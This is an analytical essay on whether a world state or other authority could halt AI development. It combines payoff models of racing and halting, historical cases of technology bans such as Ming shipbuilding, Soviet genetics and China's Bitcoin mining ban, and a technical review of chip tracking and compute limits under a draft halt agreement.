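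When *q* is 20%, halting is the best answer to a halt, because racing alone brings −120. Racing is still the best answer to a race (−180 against −240), so each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Halting becomes the best answer to a halt when *q* passes 9.1%, the point at which 100(1 − *q*) = 1,000*q* and racing alone stops being worthwhile.

The further the risk is above that line, the less trust a halt requires. At *q* = 20%, a state should halt if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will. At 10%, it would have to be about 87% sure. So if officials came to see AI as modestly more dangerous, an agreement could become much easier to reach, even with no more trust between the two governments.

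The two governments may not agree on the risk. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the first races whatever the other does, and the second, expecting this, races too. In this example, one optimistic government is enough to start a race that the other considers a terrible idea. If both put the risk below about 2.4%, neither is trapped, because each would rather race than have both halt. An outsider who saw two states racing couldn't tell from that alone whether they feared each other or were just confident that the risk was low.

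The example may make halting look worse than it is, because it assumes the same risk of catastrophe whether one state races or two. A state that halts while the other races therefore gives up the prize and gains no safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, competition makes developers careless. If a lone racer had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and two racers had more than about a 26% chance, a state would do better to halt even if its rival carried on. The example also leaves out threats, such as to sabotage a rival's data centres, which would make racing alone less attractive.

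### Taking the rival away

A ruler of the whole world has no rival to beat or lose to. AI may still be worth, say, 20 to him for better medicine, more wealth and a firmer hold on power. If *q* is his estimate of the risk, he builds it when 20(1 − *q*) is more than 1,000*q*, or when *q* is below about 2%. At 5% or 20% he stops, whereas a state facing a determined rival would race at either level.

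So the removal of the rival does make a large difference. But a ruler who puts the risk at 1% goes ahead, and the threshold rises quickly with what he hopes to gain:

| What AI is worth to the ruler | He builds if he thinks the risk of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 300 | 23% |

The loss of 1,000 is also a guess about his values. An elderly dictator who expects to die within ten years and cares little about what happens afterwards may count a catastrophe as a smaller loss than other people would. If he counts it as 500, he would accept a risk of up to 3.8% for a gain of 20.

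When two states compete, the one less worried about AI can push the other to develop it faster. A world state removes that pressure, but the decision then depends on one ruler's estimate of the danger, and there is no other government to hold back if he is wrong. Informed people's estimates range from negligible to overwhelming, so a single ruler could as easily be confident enough to build advanced AI as worried enough to forgo it.

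### What a dictator could do with AI

The economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) gives a reason to think that the ruler might gain little from AI. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died (extracts published by Caplan as *What the Future Holds*, Econlib). Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

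Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts if it can keep finding committed successors, and that foreign competition makes this difficult. To avoid falling dangerously behind freer countries, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about them, and what they learn demoralises them. In a later Econlib post (2010), he blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted Communists such as Mikhail Gorbachev. He thinks that Stalin, in the same position, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. Nobody can test that claim, and it depends heavily on the character of one man.

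If Caplan is right, a world dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind a foreign competitor. It could therefore keep its future leaders ignorant of any other way to live and reject inventions that might destabilise it. A halt to AI would suit such a regime quite well. Caplan regards this as a warning and considers movement towards world government the great political danger. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports his fear that threats such as engineered pandemics could lead governments to band together and watch everyone. A campaign to stop AI by creating a world state could have the same result.

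He estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. A longer article by 80,000 Hours roughly calculates the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century at less than 1 percent. The two figures are closer than they look, since 5 percent over ten centuries is about half a percent per century. Both are guesses, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about the inputs to its calculation.

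But Caplan also thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and AI might do that in two ways, according to the 80,000 Hours article. Advanced AI could speed up research on ageing, so that the dictator doesn't die. Or he could put an AI in charge of the army, the surveillance system and the state's computer security, and instruct it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Engineers could use error-correcting copies to keep the AI's goals from drifting, which no dictator has been able to do with a human successor.

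A ruler without rivals has the least need of AI as a weapon, but he could have the strongest personal reason to want it, depending on what he expects it to do for him. If he wants only somewhat better surveillance, he may have little reason to develop AI further, because a halt would leave him his existing systems, which already do much of what a secret police needs. Researchers have begun to measure how this surveillance affects unrest. But a more capable AI could also replace the officials, officers and informers whose loyalty he has to buy. And if he believes it could let him live for centuries, AI might be worth 300 to him instead of 20, and he would then accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 23 percent.

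He would also have a strong reason to fear AI. He already rules the world, so he has a lot to lose, and the AI or whoever operates it could become the rival he otherwise lacks. Suppose he values AI at 20 if he keeps power, counts losing power as −200, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI would let somebody overthrow him. His expected gain is then 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2, so self-interest alone would stop him from building it, even if he were certain that it could never cause a wider catastrophe.

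A ban that depends on one ruler's fears also has Caplan's succession problem. Each new ruler can reconsider it, and if one restarts the laboratories, his successors may be unable to undo the results. If each of five successive rulers has an independent 20 percent chance of lifting the ban, the chance that it survives all five is about 33 percent. Solving the succession problem could make the ban last longer, but the most promising ways of doing that use the banned technology.

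### Officials who hide things, and the ruler's own laboratory

These calculations treat the government as one person who knows the risk. A real dictator learns about the risk from officials, and the people who run an AI project have strong reasons to tell him that it is going well. If the true risk is 5% and they report 1%, a ruler with a gain of 20 will approve a project that he would have stopped had he known. Democracies make such mistakes too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can sometimes expose them. In a world dictatorship, even scientists who might otherwise have contradicted the official figure from abroad would work for the same government.

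Officials might also hide entire projects. A world state ends the rivalry between governments, but its generals, police chiefs and provincial governors still compete with each other, perhaps for the ruler's job. Their situation may look much more like the race between two states, because the first to get a powerful and obedient AI could defeat the others. The threat of punishment would deter many of them. An official who would gain 100 from a secret project and lose 1,000 if caught should stay out of it once the chance of being caught is above about 9 percent. But some of the officials who are supposed to catch him may want an AI of their own.

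Banning AI for everyone else would be more attractive to the ruler than a complete halt. It would still protect him from being overthrown with someone else's AI, and he would keep the benefits. He could also develop his own AI slowly. Suppose a rushed project carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a slow one a 1% risk. With a gain of 20, the rushed project is worth −31 to him, a complete halt is worth 0 and the slow project is worth about 10. So he closes every other laboratory and keeps his own. He might sincerely describe this as a safety policy, and it would reduce the danger if the slow project really were that much safer, but AI development would continue.

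Nobody in an authoritarian world state could hold the ruler to a ban on AI, so a ban that formally applied to the government would last only as long as the government wanted it. Exempting the government would also weaken the ban on everyone else, because a working laboratory needs a supply of advanced chips and expert staff, and it produces weights that somebody could steal.

These models give some support to the claim that a government able to stop AI would do so. A ruler without rivals has no reason to rush. If he also takes a danger of 5 or 20 percent seriously and wants little from AI, he has no reason to build it at all. But the payoffs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the ruler's beliefs and ambitions, which the models take as given. Anyone counting on a world dictator to halt AI has to assume that he believes in the danger, that his officials tell him the truth, and that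 he would turn down a private AI that might keep him in power forever.

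## Historical evidence: states that tried to stop a technology or a science

Models can help explain why a ruler might ban a technology, but we need historical evidence to learn whether people obeyed. No ruler who tried such a ban governed the whole world, so the cases can't test a world state directly, but they can test two explanations of why some bans hold. The first is that the government has no rival to fear. The second is that the technology offers little power or profit, so few people want to break the ban. The first suggests that a world state's ban on AI would hold, because the state would have no rivals, while the second suggests that it might not, because AI is extremely valuable.

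### Ships and guns

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He, a court eunuch, led seven huge fleets into the Indian Ocean, after which the Ming dynasty stopped sending them. Historians usually blame the cost, or the need to defend the northern border against the Mongols. Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, argues that the voyages made money and that the problem was who received it. Emperor Yongle let his eunuchs pay for the fleets from the common treasury but kept the proceeds for his own projects, so the officials who had to raise the funds got none of the profits.

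Yongle suspended the voyages in 1421, after lightning burned down three new palace halls and officials used the occasion to complain. He restarted them in 1424 and died six months later. His son cancelled them, and his grandson sent out one more fleet in 1431. When the grandson died in 1435, the new emperor was eight years old, too young to stop the officials. They abolished naval posts, had ocean-going ships broken up or rebuilt as boats that couldn't sail the deep sea, and cancelled most orders of goods for export. They also gave the emperor a fixed income, so that later emperors couldn't pay for a fleet as earlier emperors had. Some later emperors tried to revive the voyages but failed.

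In the most famous case of an autocracy giving up a technology, officials imposed the ban on their emperor. Before they won, the policy had changed four times in about ten years, depending on who controlled the throne.

The officials had much less success with small boats. The dynasty had banned private overseas trade since 1371, on pain of death, and smuggling grew quickly once the state fleets stopped. Most of the smuggling cases that Siu found in court records involved local officials or military officers. In 1567 the court gave up and made private trade legal. A few enormous ships in government yards were easy to get rid of, but thousands of small ones, whose owners shared the profits with the coastguard, were not. (The likeness to AI is loose. The Ming stopped an expensive state programme, and AI companies mostly pay their own way.)

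The popular story that Japan gave up guns is misleading. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, reports that Japanese historians reject it because the archives are full of records of guns. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, claimed in a 1979 book that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost gun-free, and both advocates and opponents of gun control have repeated his claim. But villagers in the main parts of one domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In another domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 and the warriors only 200. Farmers used them to hunt and to frighten boar and deer away from crops. The "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered villagers to surrender every kind of weapon but mostly collected swords.

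But the shoguns did control gun manufacture. They paid gunsmiths to stay idle, limited who could make guns, and put a magistrate in charge of the workshops at Nagahama. The gunsmiths of Sakai, another centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 and no more than about 500 a year by 1700. Peace also reduced demand, and historians disagree about how much of the decline it explains. Alexander Astroth, quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), argues that manufacturing and innovation stopped because the shogunate deliberately ended them, not because peace had made guns irrelevant.

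Astroth's account of Japan, if right, is a better precedent for a halt to AI than Perrin's. The shoguns left existing guns in use and stopped people from making better ones, which is roughly what a halt means. This policy lasted until rural disorder and Perry's warships made guns urgent again, but the shoguns were helped by Japan's isolation and by how slowly guns improved. A Japanese musket from 1600 still worked in 1800, and nobody could turn old muskets into modern rifles by thinking of a better method.

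### Two Soviet sciences

The Soviet government tried to stop genetics while the country faced a powerful rival. In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which condemned genetics as a bourgeois falsehood. Stalin had edited the report. Ministries then dismissed geneticists, closed their laboratories, replaced textbooks and ordered stocks of experimental fruit flies destroyed. Geneticists knew that resistance could be fatal, because Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had died in prison in 1943.

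The ban weakened after Stalin's death in 1953 but lasted in some form until Nikita Khrushchev, who also liked Lysenko, fell from power in October 1964. Lysenko lost his institute a few months later. Some genetics research had survived under other names. Physicists sheltered geneticists in radiation institutes protected by the atomic programme, and Dmitri Belyaev began breeding tame foxes, which he could present as physiology research. This preserved some expertise, but Soviet genetics still fell behind. Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, when most Soviet biologists couldn't teach genetics.

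A dictatorship can therefore wreck a science at home even when a rival is advancing it. But Stalin mistakenly thought genetics was worthless when he banned it. Lysenko had promised him bigger harvests, and the people who knew better were afraid to say so. A ruler who banned AI, by contrast, would probably know that it was valuable.

Soviet physics fared better than genetics under Stalin, despite the same ideology, because the leadership saw its value. In 1949 officials planned a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, as the agricultural academy had condemned genetics, but then cancelled it. According to a well-known account, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, had warned that the bomb depended on both theories.

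The campaign against cybernetics ended in a similar way. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and AI grew partly out of it. From about 1950 Soviet newspapers and philosophers attacked it as a reactionary pseudoscience, objecting especially to comparisons between brains and machines. But nobody banned computers. Sergei Lebedev's team had a working one in Kiev by 1951, and designers of nuclear weapons and missiles wanted as much computing power as they could get. Anatoly Kitov, an army officer, read Wiener's book in a secret military library. In 1955 he and two mathematicians defended cybernetics in the country's main philosophy journal, and by 1961 the Party had included cybernetics in its official programme.

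That reversal took about five years. The case is the only one of these that concerns computing ideas, and it is also the weakest ban, because it restricted what people could say in public while the state continued to build computers. A government that condemned AI in its newspapers while training models in its defence laboratories would be doing much the same.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

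China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest parallel to a ban on AI training, because enforcing it meant finding chips and the electricity that ran them. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to guess numbers, and the network pays new bitcoin to whoever guesses right. The network's total guessing speed, called the hashrate, is now measured in exahashes per second. One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

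The Chinese government announced its crackdown in May 2021 to control financial risk. In June the global hashrate fell by 38 percent, and Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, took this as a sign that Chinese miners had stopped all at once. The table combines Cambridge University's figures up to January 2022, including one for April 2021 reported by Fortune (2021), with later estimates from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026).

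| Date | China's estimated share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

The zero was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, groups that share the work and the rewards. Nobody could have built a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month, so the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concluded that many miners had probably carried on behind foreign proxy servers and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. They had also spread out into small sites and used electricity from outside the public grid. An inspector who relied on the same data in July 2021 would have wrongly believed that mining in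 China had stopped.

The later figures aren't strictly comparable. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) uses a different method, which blends data from mining pools with sales of mining machines and the software that runs on them. Hashrate Index's owner, Luxor, also sells services to miners. But if the latest estimate is even roughly right, China's illegal industry now does more computing than the legal one did. Its 12.2 percent share is about 115 exahashes a second, whereas before the ban China had 46 percent of a network of roughly 150, or about 70. Today's machines are far more efficient, so the industry may not use more electricity than it did then. If they need 20 joules for every trillion guesses, which is typical of recent models, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts, more than Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025.

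That is a lot of electricity for miners to use despite a ban in one of the world's most capable surveillance states. Perhaps the authorities can't find the miners, or perhaps they have stopped trying very hard, since the ban was meant to limit financial risk, which doesn't require catching everyone. They still enforce it in some places. Philpot attributes China's recent decline in mining partly to enforcement in Xinjiang, though a halving of the bitcoin price has also led miners around the world to switch off old machines.

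The ban also did little to reduce mining worldwide. The global hashrate fell to 57 exahashes a second in late June 2021 but was back at 194 by December, close to its level before the ban. Between April and August, the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent, partly because Chinese owners shipped their machines abroad. Under a world state, miners would have had no foreign country to move to, but the state would still have had to deal with those who stayed and kept mining.

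People training a frontier model would probably find it harder to hide than Bitcoin miners do. Each mining machine can work almost alone in a shed beside a small dam, whereas ordinary frontier training needs many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The government that shut the big Chinese mining sites within weeks could presumably do the same to big AI data centres. People who only want to run a stolen model could hide much more like miners do. An inspector who finds a Bitcoin chip also knows at once that it is for mining, because it can do nothing else, while AI chips have many legal uses.

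Venezuela's ban went differently because the state was a miner too. The government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, during a severe electricity shortage, and the country's hashrate then rose by about 20 percent in a quarter, from about 5 to 6 exahashes. According to a report that Philpot cites, the state runs the overwhelming majority of Venezuelan mining and has been closing down private miners who use the residential grid. The increase is small in absolute terms and may just mean that the state captured more spare energy. Still, the government is forbidding mining to everyone else while continuing to mine itself, which is what the models suggest a world dictator might do with AI.

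### Bans without a dictator

Ordinary regulators and treaties have imposed several long-lasting restraints. Regulation helped stall American nuclear power, for example. In 1973 the government expected reactors to supply about 56 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed near 20 percent. Slowing demand for electricity and higher interest rates also helped make new plants uneconomic. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

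Nobody built secret reactors to get around the rules, because coal and gas produced the same electricity. An AI that could do the work of a thousand researchers has no such substitute. The restraint also covered only civilian use, while the US Navy kept putting reactors into submarines and aircraft carriers, where coal and gas could not replace them.

Human cloning has been possible in principle since 1996, when scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries have banned it, though the United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. Technical difficulty can only partly explain this, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. The more important reason is probably that cloning a person achieves little. A government that wanted clever soldiers would have to wait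 twenty years for the clones to grow up, and couldn't be sure they would be clever.

There has been one known breach of the rules against germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used a forged ethics approval to edit embryos in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born in 2018. Many countries prohibited this, but China's rules had no clear criminal penalty. The public found out when a journalist discovered the trial's registration and He Jiankui posted videos about it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then made such experiments a specific crime.

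One man with a small team got past the rules of an authoritarian state, and he might have stayed hidden for longer if he hadn't wanted to be famous. In that respect he is more like a future researcher who can train a dangerous model cheaply than a company with a gigawatt data centre. But the damage he could do was limited to a few children, and the authorities could stop him after the first experiment. They might not have that chance after a first experiment with superintelligence.

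Nuclear non-proliferation is the most encouraging precedent for a ban on a powerful technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under a treaty in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build them, and international inspectors check their nuclear material. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for protection, gave up secret weapons programmes under American pressure. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

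Supporters of an AI treaty often cite this success, with some reason, because enriching uranium and training frontier models both require large, specialised facilities. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries into those that may have the bomb and those that may not. The great powers enforced it partly because they kept their own weapons, which they continued to improve. A similar arrangement for AI would leave the American and Chinese laboratories open, but a halt would have to close them.

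The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that applied to everyone. When the convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet government was one of its three official depositaries, but it had just set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation, to develop new germ weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. It attracted Soviet biologists partly because the military would pay to rebuild a field that Lysenko had ruined.

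In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. The outside world learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention had no inspectors and relied on governments to enforce it themselves, but the Soviet police were helping to hide the weapons.

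The secret police of an authoritarian world state would be at least as useful for guarding a forbidden laboratory as for searching for one, the role people usually imagine for them. A scientist who discovered the world government's secret AI project also could not defect to another country as Pasechnik did.

### Which explanation fits?

| Case | Single authority or rivals | Military value | Visibility | How long the restraint held | What survived in hiding |
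|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming ocean fleets | Single authority in China, no naval rival | Some, but little against the Mongols | Very high | About 200 years, to the end of the dynasty | Private trade, legal from 1567 |
| Gunmaking in Tokugawa Japan | Single authority, few foreign threats | High | Workshops high, single guns low | About 250 years | Little; many villagers kept guns openly |
| Soviet genetics | Strong rival | Low in the leaders' view | Medium | About 16 years | Research under other names |
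| Soviet cybernetics | Strong rival | High | Writing high, military work low | About 5 years | Military computing |
| Chinese Bitcoin mining | Rivals, but no threat from their mining | Almost none | Large sites high, small ones low | Since 2021, with many breaches | Roughly 12% of world mining |
| US nuclear power | Rivals, but no threat from their reactors | Low for power stations; the navy was exempt | Very high | About 35 years without a successful new start | Nothing known |
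| Human cloning and germline editing | Many countries | Low | Low | Decades | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Rivals | Extremely high | Medium to high | Since 1970, with exceptions | Several secret programmes |
| Ban on biological weapons | Rivals | Uncertain, but the Soviet army wanted them | Low | The Soviet Union never kept it | A huge Soviet state programme |

The absence of rivals helps to explain the two longest cases. The Ming could scrap their fleet because no other state was sending one, and the shoguns' policy ended soon after a stronger foreign power appeared. But a ban can last for decades even among rivals if the technology gives them no important advantage over one another, as with cloning. And even without a threatening rival, Chinese smugglers kept going to sea in 1500 and Chinese miners kept mining cryptocurrency in 2022. They were competing for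 money, as some people would under a world state.

Low value is the better explanation overall. It explains why nobody builds secret power reactors, why human cloning never became an industry, and why smuggling and mining survived harsh laws. Genetics was valuable but didn't look valuable to Stalin, so the explanation evidently depends on what people believe a technology will do for them. The real exception is nuclear non-proliferation. Dozens of governments have gone without nuclear weapons, which would have made them much safer from invasion, because stronger states offered protection, threatened punishment, or both.

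The size of the activity may matter as much as either explanation. Governments closed the shipyards, the big mining sites and, by accident or design, the market for new reactors. They had far more trouble stopping fishing boats that also carried silk, or a few racks of chips in a barn. The Soviet weapons programme stayed hidden despite its enormous size, but a state was hiding it. For private AI developers, the historical record agrees with the technical evidence so far that a determined government could probably stop large training runs quickly, but would then face a long and only partly successful hunt for small ones.

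How much small violations matter depends on the purpose of the ban. China can tolerate 12 percent of the banned activity continuing if it mainly wants to protect its banks. But an AI ban that stopped 88 percent of the activity would fail if a hidden laboratory with a thousand chips could build something that killed everyone. As long as such a laboratory can't do that, the remaining violations are mostly harmless.

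On both explanations, AI looks difficult to ban in 2026 because it promises money and military power and the leading countries are rivals. A world state would remove the rivalry but not the promise of money and power. A ban would be easier if rulers came to believe that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, including them. There is no good precedent for that. Leaders have feared that nuclear weapons could destroy their countries, and most who had them kept them, but that case differs because building a bomb does not set it off.

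### Why these cases can mislead

A world state's ban would probably be stronger in some ways than the bans dictators have imposed. When Japan wanted modern guns, it could buy them from foreigners, and Soviet scientists who wanted to catch up in genetics could read American research. If nobody anywhere had been allowed to continue, there would be nothing to copy. Rediscovering the methods might take decades, but people who had kept the old papers and a few models might be able to resume almost immediately.

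Gaps in the historical record make bans look less effective in some cases and more effective in others. If a government suppresses a technology early enough, historians have no record of what it might have become. Perhaps hundreds of inventions disappeared this way. The famous cases therefore overrepresent technologies that came back, or that flourished elsewhere and showed what the banning country had missed. Successful cheating also leaves few records. If Pasechnik had not defected, people might still cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a ban that every great power obeyed.

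Nine cases are also too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Bans would look less effective if the list included American alcohol prohibition, and more effective if it included the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the technologies in the nine cases also changed slowly enough for officials to learn from their mistakes. The Ming court took almost two centuries to learn that it couldn't stop private trade. If AI training keeps getting cheaper at close to its recent rate, a government that bans it will have much less time to find out what it has missed.

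## Technical evidence: what an authority would have to control

To halt AI, an authority would have to control chips, the training runs that use them, the research that makes training cheaper, and the weights of models that already exist. Chips and large training runs are much easier to find than research ideas or copied weights. Most of the detailed work on how to control all four comes from MIRI, whose staff want a halt but have written at length about how one could fail.

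### Chips

New AI chips come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants support the process behind most AI chips. Those plants need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips also need. An authority with permanent inspectors at these sites could count nearly every new chip as it left the factory. China is developing its own supply chain, so there would be more plants to watch, but nobody is likely to build such a plant in secret soon, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, as Peter Barnett notes in *The Closing Window*.

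Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track, because their owners can resell or move them. Sales records would lead investigators to most of them. Even secret government projects probably bought their chips from an ordinary supplier at some point. But smuggled chips have false records or none. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an American case in which one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, or roughly 5,000 chips at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

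An authority would have to find old chips too, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips it misses, whatever their share of the total. It could find 99 percent of the world's computing power and still miss enough to train a frontier model. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, so 100,000 H100s would be less than 1 percent of the total. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they could do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than twice what xAI used to train Grok 4.

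To train a frontier model on the missing chips with ordinary methods, though, someone would have to gather them in one place, and a site that large is conspicuous. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sites with more than 10,000 chips usually have big buildings, electrical substations and a heat signature that satellites can see. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car, so they are much harder to find, but they are nearly useless for frontier training.

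Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what they are being used for. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent large training runs while letting people keep using existing AI. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use or rerun a sample of the work that an owner has declared. Chips that enforced the rules themselves would be less intrusive, but a 2024 estimate put versions that could resist a competent government two to five years away, and Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress by late 2025. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, the last resort is to switch it off, which also takes away AI systems that people already use.

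Destroying the chips would be simpler to check. If governments also dismantled the factories, a country that wanted to restart might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips anyway, because they doubt the extra safety is worth giving up so much useful AI.

### Training runs

The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 sets these limits:

| Limit | What it applies to | Rule above the limit |
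|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | Inspectors must approve the run and check that it uses only permitted methods |
| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training, including any further training of older models | Banned |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | Banned |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any cluster of chips | The owner must register it and keep it in a monitored building |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ban would allow. The draft would let people keep using the models they have, but nobody could train a new one from scratch on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or Grok 4.

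Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computing power used instead. They chose a level that they think is safe with 2025 methods, with some margin for better ones. They set a separate limit on post-training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the ones that people have downloaded, but they may be able to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

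The limit on clusters is supposed to make the limit on training enforceable. Suppose someone owns sixteen H100s, the most that an owner may keep without registering. Each can do 990 trillion operations a second, and at 40 percent utilisation the group does

16 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

Sixteen chips would therefore take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which training is banned. Few people would wait that long, and the chips would be badly out of date by then. But they would pass the monitoring limit in about 18 days and the limit for post-training in about six months, so the authority would have to rely on the owner's honesty for smaller projects.

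The authors' own assumptions are less comfortable. If the chips use 8-bit numbers, which they can process twice as fast, and run at 50 percent utilisation, they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. On those assumptions, the draft's timetable for finding clusters looks like this:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | How hard it is to find | Time to reach the ban | Deadline for finding all clusters this big |
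|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Possibly difficult, especially below this size | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest sites, the authorities are supposed to find each cluster at about the time it could first break the ban. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves almost no room for delay. It also assumes that governments have spent the previous months locating chips and training inspectors, so an authority starting from nothing would probably miss several deadlines.

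The limit of sixteen chips is an acknowledged compromise. A limit of one or two would leave less computing power unmonitored, but the authority would have to find far more owners. MIRI's *Summary* compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and says that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. So the limit leaves ordinary people alone, which matters a good deal to whether a halt needs a police state.

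Two technical changes could weaken these limits even if nobody broke them. The first is distributed training, in which clusters in different places work on one model. If it became efficient enough, many permitted clusters could together do what the rules forbid any one of them to do. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on it. Governments could respond by lowering the cluster limit, though Barnett expects that to make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. They could also watch internet traffic for signs of such training, but he thinks this might fail against a competent opponent. The second change is inference scaling, in which a finished model computes for longer to get better answers, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover that extra computation.

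### How better methods wear down the limits

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is useful only while a dangerous model needs more compute than that. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites range from 3× to 60× per year. The 3× figure comes from a study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The 60× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it identifies the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it, then measures how fast that requirement fell. The weighted average is 60× per year, but the median is 16×.

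Other estimates mostly fall in between. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds yearly falls of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable because it has so little data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also estimates about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the truth is between 2 and 50, though its author acknowledges that his answer might vary from day to day.

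Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. Better methods would have to cut that by a factor of 1,000 before someone could train it at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log(1,000) ÷ log(*r*) years. That is 6.3 years if *r* is 3, but only 1.7 years if *r* is 60.

A halt would also restrict research, so progress should slow. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that if such research became illegal, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. (This is Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement.) He calls the figure informal and speculative, and it depends on whether people believe that the authorities will punish them. If progress slows in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort makes the limit last ten times as long:

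| Fall in compute needed each year | No limits on research | Effort falls to 10% | Effort falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 63 years | 630 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 17 years | 170 years |

The table shows that the success of the research ban matters more than which estimate of the current rate of progress is right. Even at the fastest rate, a halt lasts 17 years if the ban removes 90 percent of research effort, while at the slowest rate a halt without a ban lasts about six. The table's specific dates, such as 2656, are not reliable enough to plan around.

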